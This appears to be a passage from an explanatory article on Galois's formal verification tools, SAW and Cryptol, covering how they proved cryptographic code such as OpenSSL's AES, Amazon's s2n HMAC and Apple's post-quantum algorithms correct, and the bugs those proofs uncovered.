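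It is less clear how far AI has removed the need for experts. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at Galois found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". A later Galois article, *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, argues more optimistically that AI can automate the hardest parts of verification and make it easier for non-experts. Galois sells verification services, so it has an interest in that prediction. Non-experts would still have to decide what to prove, which StormBound's players never had to do because Galois chose the properties for them.

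## Proving cryptographic code correct with the Software Analysis Workbench

Deciding what to prove is a large part of verifying most software. This is easier for cryptographic code, because a published standard usually defines exactly what an algorithm must compute. Tomb's main project at Galois, the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), uses these definitions. SAW can show that a small piece of code gives the right answer for every input, whereas StormBound's players helped check fairly simple properties of a large body of C code.

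### From compiled code to a proof

SAW works on compiled code, which is simpler than C or Java source. A compiler turns C into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between source and machine code, and turns Java into bytecode for the Java virtual machine. SAW then uses a library called Crucible to run a function symbolically. In *Developing Tools for Formal Specification and Verification*, Scott (2026) gives the example of a function that returns the item at index idx in a two-item array. Crucible produces a formula for the result and the condition that idx must be 0 or 1, because any other value would read outside the array.

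SAW also turns the user's specification into a formula and uses an automatic prover to compare the two formulas. The prover may show that they always agree, find a counterexample, or run out of time before doing either. SAW can stop before the comparison if the symbolic run reveals a memory error or undefined behaviour.

Tomb compared his two "find first set" functions with a six-line script. The script loads the bitcode, extracts a formula from each function, and uses a prover called ABC to check whether they are equal. For the 64-bit versions, ABC found the counterexample 0x8000000000000000, which has a 1 only in the top bit.

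The right answer for this input is 64, but the loop returns 32. The loop shifts a 1 to the left and finds no match in the first 31 positions. At the 32nd, the 1 reaches the top bit of the 32-bit constant, which C uses as the sign, so with ordinary compilers the constant becomes negative. C then widens it to 64 bits for the comparison and keeps it negative by filling the upper half with 1s, which gives 0xFFFFFFFF80000000. One of those extra 1s lines up with the input's top bit, so the loop stops 32 positions too early.

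The loop gives the same wrong answer, 32, for every non-zero number whose lower 32 bits are all 0. Tomb's repair worked because a 64-bit constant keeps its single 1 as it is shifted through all 64 bit positions.

Functions that change memory need a fuller specification. Tomb's example swaps two bytes, x and y, by combining them three times with "exclusive or", an operation that gives 0 when both bits are the same. The specification states that the function receives pointers to two separate bytes, and that afterwards the first location holds y and the second holds x. SAW's proof covers only calls that fit this description, so it can be correct even though the function fails when a caller passes the same address twice. In that case, the first step combines the byte with itself, which replaces its value with 0.

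### Why cryptography suits the method

Tomb gave four reasons why this approach works well for cryptographic code: the code is usually short, its inputs and outputs have small fixed sizes, its running time is bounded, and specifications already exist. Bounded running time matters because symbolic execution has to go through every repetition of a loop. Because the sizes are also fixed, the number of cases is finite, and the prover could in principle check them all. Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for all programs, therefore does not rule out an answer here, although computing it may still take too long.

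The existing specifications are mostly standards documents in English and mathematical notation, so somebody has to translate them into a form SAW can use. Galois designed Cryptol for this. Its types include exact lengths in bits, which helps prevent a common kind of mistake. In one of Tomb's examples, a function adds two n-bit numbers and its type requires a result of n + 1 bits, so there is always room for the carry. *High-assurance Cryptography* (Archer, DuBuisson and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cryptol specifications existed by then for nearly every standardised or proposed cryptographic algorithm.

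Tomb led work on both Cryptol and SAW, but Cryptol predates his leadership. Galois released it publicly in 2008, only a year after he joined, so the original design was probably well under way when he arrived. Galois made it open source in 2014. Scott dates SAW to 2012, while Archer and colleagues date its release to mid-2015, so development probably began in 2012. SAW's first licence allowed only non-commercial use. Galois later replaced it with the permissive BSD licence to encourage wider adoption, according to the company's *New BSD-Licensed SAW Release*.

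In their slides, Archer and colleagues list 17 people, including Tomb, who worked on high-assurance cryptography at Galois, and note that there were many more. It is therefore reasonable to credit Tomb with directing SAW's development for some years, but not with inventing Cryptol or doing every proof that used the tools.

### Encryption and signatures

One early target was OpenSSL's implementation of AES, a widely used encryption algorithm. Once the specification and the code matched, the proof ran completely automatically but took several hours. An OpenSSL developer wrote most of the script, which is some evidence that people outside Galois could use SAW, though an OpenSSL developer knows far more about cryptographic code than most programmers. The proof went into a separate copy of the OpenSSL code, not the main project.

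Archer and colleagues reported figures for three other programs. SHA-384 is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short, fixed-length value. ECDSA is a digital signature algorithm, used to show who issued a message.

| Program | Lines of code | Size of the logical model | Steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 in Bouncy Castle (Java) | 817 | 1 MB | No division needed | 40 minutes |
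| SHA-384 in libgcrypt (C) | 423 | 3.2 MB | 10 | 160 minutes |
| ECDSA by Galois (Java) | 2,348 | More than 5 GB | 48 | 10 minutes |

The longest program took the least time because the team divided its proof into 48 parts, each with its own specification. Once SAW proves that a multiplication function meets its specification, for example, it can use that specification wherever other code calls the function instead of analysing the function again. This saves a lot of computation, but someone has to write each specification.

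In his 2017 talk, Tomb gave different figures for the signature code, saying it had about 4,500 lines and a proof script of about 1,500 lines that ran in three and a half minutes on his laptop. Neither talk explains the difference, but the code may have grown, or the two counts may cover different files.

Archer and colleagues mention three bugs in this code. The program failed to clear some intermediate results from memory, used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", and lost a carry in a step called modular reduction. Tomb described the lost carry in detail. The program stores a large number as a row of 32-bit words, and at one point it adds a correction between 1 and 4 to the first word. If the sum does not fit, a 1 must carry over to the next word. The programmer had written "=" where "+=" was needed, which overwrote the carry.

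Depending on the correction, only one to four of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of the first word produce a carry there. Testing found the bug after two hours and eight billion reductions, and ABC found it in 20 seconds. The 20 seconds does not include writing the proof script, which probably took much longer than two hours. But the script also checked the rest of the algorithm, and a tester who did not know about the bug could easily have stopped before the eight billionth trial.

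OpenSSL once had a very similar bug. Tomb told his audience that it was discovered the day before version 0.9.8g was released and was fixed six months later. Many users were slow to upgrade, and a description of an exploit appeared four years later. The code broke no rules of the programming language, so a tool without a specification could not have found the bug.

### Amazon's s2n

SAW's best-known early use was on s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections. Amazon introduced s2n in June 2015 and stressed its simplicity, which was meant to make it easier to audit and test. Galois' *Part one*, the first of three posts about the project, argues that this simplicity also made s2n easier to verify.

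The project began with HMAC, a way to compute a short code from a secret key and a message. A recipient who has the key can repeat the calculation and detect any change to the message. The standard defines it in one line:

HMAC(K, text) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ text))

Here H is a hash function, K₀ is the key K adjusted to a fixed length, and opad and ipad are fixed patterns of bits. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

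This formula takes the whole message at once, but s2n receives messages from the network in pieces and processes each piece as it arrives. To relate the code to the formula, Chudnov, Collins and colleagues (*Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n*, 2018) wrote a second Cryptol specification that works piece by piece, and used SAW to check the C code against it. They then used Coq, an interactive theorem prover, to show that the second specification gives the same result as the formula however the message is divided. They also linked the formula to an earlier proof that, given certain assumptions about the hash function, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish HMAC's output from random bits.

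Chudnov and colleagues acknowledge that their result falls short of a full proof, although it covers far more cases than testing. SAW does not support induction, the usual way to prove something for every length, so they checked only three key lengths and six message lengths for each of six hash functions, 108 combinations in all. These lengths cover every branch of the code but not every possible message, which can be as long as 16 kilobytes. The Coq proof also relies on a fact about joining messages that SAW checked only for some lengths, and the team assumed that the hash functions themselves were correct.

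From November 2016, s2n's build system reran the proofs whenever a developer proposed a change. By the time the paper went to press, it had done this 956 times. The team had needed to update the proof by hand only three times, and each update was ready before the developers had finished reviewing the change. The proof was less robust than 956 runs might suggest, because many of the changes did not touch the verified code. The team also planted realistic mistakes in copies of the code to check that the tools would reject them.

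The HMAC proof took about three months of engineering work, as did the proof of a random number generator. Proving the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection, took eight months, partly because SAW needed new features. The handshake proof exposed a bug in s2n, which the developers promptly fixed. Tomb was one of the paper's twelve authors, who are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

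Later proofs were larger. Dodds (2022) reports in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that verifying two algorithms in AWS LibCrypto, another Amazon library, took experienced Galois engineers about nine person-months. The code in such libraries is hard to verify because developers have optimised it heavily over many years, and each optimisation needs its own small proof that it did not change the result. A proof that reruns on every change also has to be fast, usually finishing within an hour. Dodds warns that engineers are likely to switch off a proof that holds up a release for no good reason.

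### What a proof leaves to trust

Dodds considers the specifications at the edges of a proof its riskiest parts. They describe how other code will call the verified code and how the libraries it depends on behave. For example, the proof of the byte-swapping function does not apply when a caller breaks the rule about separate bytes. Galois audits these specifications and, where possible, tests them against the real system. It also writes them in Cryptol so that a client's engineers can read them.

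The proofs also usually assume that the compiler translates the code faithfully. SAW can avoid this assumption for routines written directly in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. *Macaw* (2024), a paper about a Galois toolkit, describes how SAW reads x86-64 machine code and checks it against a specification. This works for programs in which C code manages the memory and the machine code only reads and writes what the C code has set aside.

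SAW and Cryptol can have bugs too. Hackage's *Changelog for cryptol-3.5.0* (2026) records that in August 2024 Cryptol's developers fixed a bug that could make its built-in elliptic curve functions return wrong results. Planting mistakes in the code, as the s2n team did, is a sensible precaution against some such bugs, but it can only show that the tools catch those particular mistakes.

### Extracting a specification without pointers

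In 2017 Tomb said that his team had design ideas for removing SAW's limits on loops and on the layout of memory. The memory limit matters when the layout can vary from run to run, as it does with a linked list, a chain of records in which each record points to the next. A C function that adds up the numbers in a list works for a list of any length, but a SAW proof by symbolic execution has to fix the number of records in advance, so a proof for lists of three records does not cover lists of four.

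Tomb and ten colleagues addressed this limit in a paper at the OOPSLA programming conference. He, Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *A Type System for Extracting Functional Specifications from Memory-Safe Imperative Programs*, use types that describe memory as well as values. A type checker confirms that the code handles its pointers safely. In the process, it extracts a function that does the same calculation without any pointers. For the linked list, the result would look roughly like this:

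sum(empty list) = 0
sum(x followed by rest) = x + sum(rest)

Someone still has to prove that this function meets the intended specification. But the function is now ordinary mathematics, so a proof by induction can cover lists of every length.

Sometimes the pointers are safe only if a number has the right value, as when a program uses it to choose an item in an array. The type checker then adds a check to the extracted function, and the user has to prove that the check never fails. Unlike the run-time checks in Sage, the checks in the 2021 system appear only in the extracted function, so they don't change the program itself. If the user cannot prove one, the verification is incomplete.

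The team built the method into SAW as an extension called Heapster. *Scaling Formal Verification with Specification Extraction*, SoS-VO's summary of a talk by Edwin Westbrook of Galois, explains that users give each function a type similar to those in Rust, a language whose compiler enforces memory safety. Heapster can derive these types automatically for Rust programs. Westbrook argued that a failed type check is easier to understand than a failure in other automated tools, and that the method needs much less time and expertise than writing proofs about pointers by hand. The summary gives no measurements to support this.

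Paul He of the University of Pennsylvania and Westbrook are listed first on the paper, and the other Galois authors follow alphabetically, which suggests that they led the work and that Tomb had a smaller part. *Rely-Guarantee Semantics for Separation-Logic-Based Specification Extraction* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, later proved the type system sound and checked the proofs in Coq. That makes the method more trustworthy, although Heapster's code could still contain mistakes.

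### SAW and Cryptol in 2025 and 2026

Both tools remained in active development after Tomb left for Amazon. Galois' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists them among the company's core verification tools. Cryptol 3.3.0 appeared in March 2025, 3.4.0 in November and 3.5.0 in January 2026. SAW 1.5 can verify code in Rust, C, Java and SPARK, and Galois no longer labels its Rust support experimental. The same release removed Heapster, which Galois had already deprecated. The theory behind Heapster is still valid, but the current version of SAW no longer offers this way around the problem of pointers. The announcement gives no reason for the removal.

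Galois has since found another way to deal with unlimited sizes. Its *Announcing Isabelle support for SAW* describes a translator from Cryptol to Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. The example is a Cryptol function that converts an n-bit number into an integer. SAW can prove the function correct for 16 bits, or any other width the user picks, but not for all widths at once. In Isabelle, a short proof covers every width.

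Relying on the translator means accepting some unproved steps. SAW can write out a goal for Isabelle and report it as "Valid" before anyone has proved it, on the assumption that the user will do so. No one has formally proved that the translation preserves a specification's meaning, which would be difficult because Cryptol has no complete mathematical definition. Galois recommends testing that the original and translated specifications give the same results on concrete inputs.

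Galois developed the translator with Apple, which used it to verify ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Apple published the code and the proofs together. According to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks*, the proofs took more than 50,000 steps and assume that the compiler is correct. They also uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that, in rare cases, inputs could exceed the expected range and lead to incorrect output. Ordinary testing would probably have missed this error, and could easily have missed the lost carry in Galois's signature code a decade earlier.
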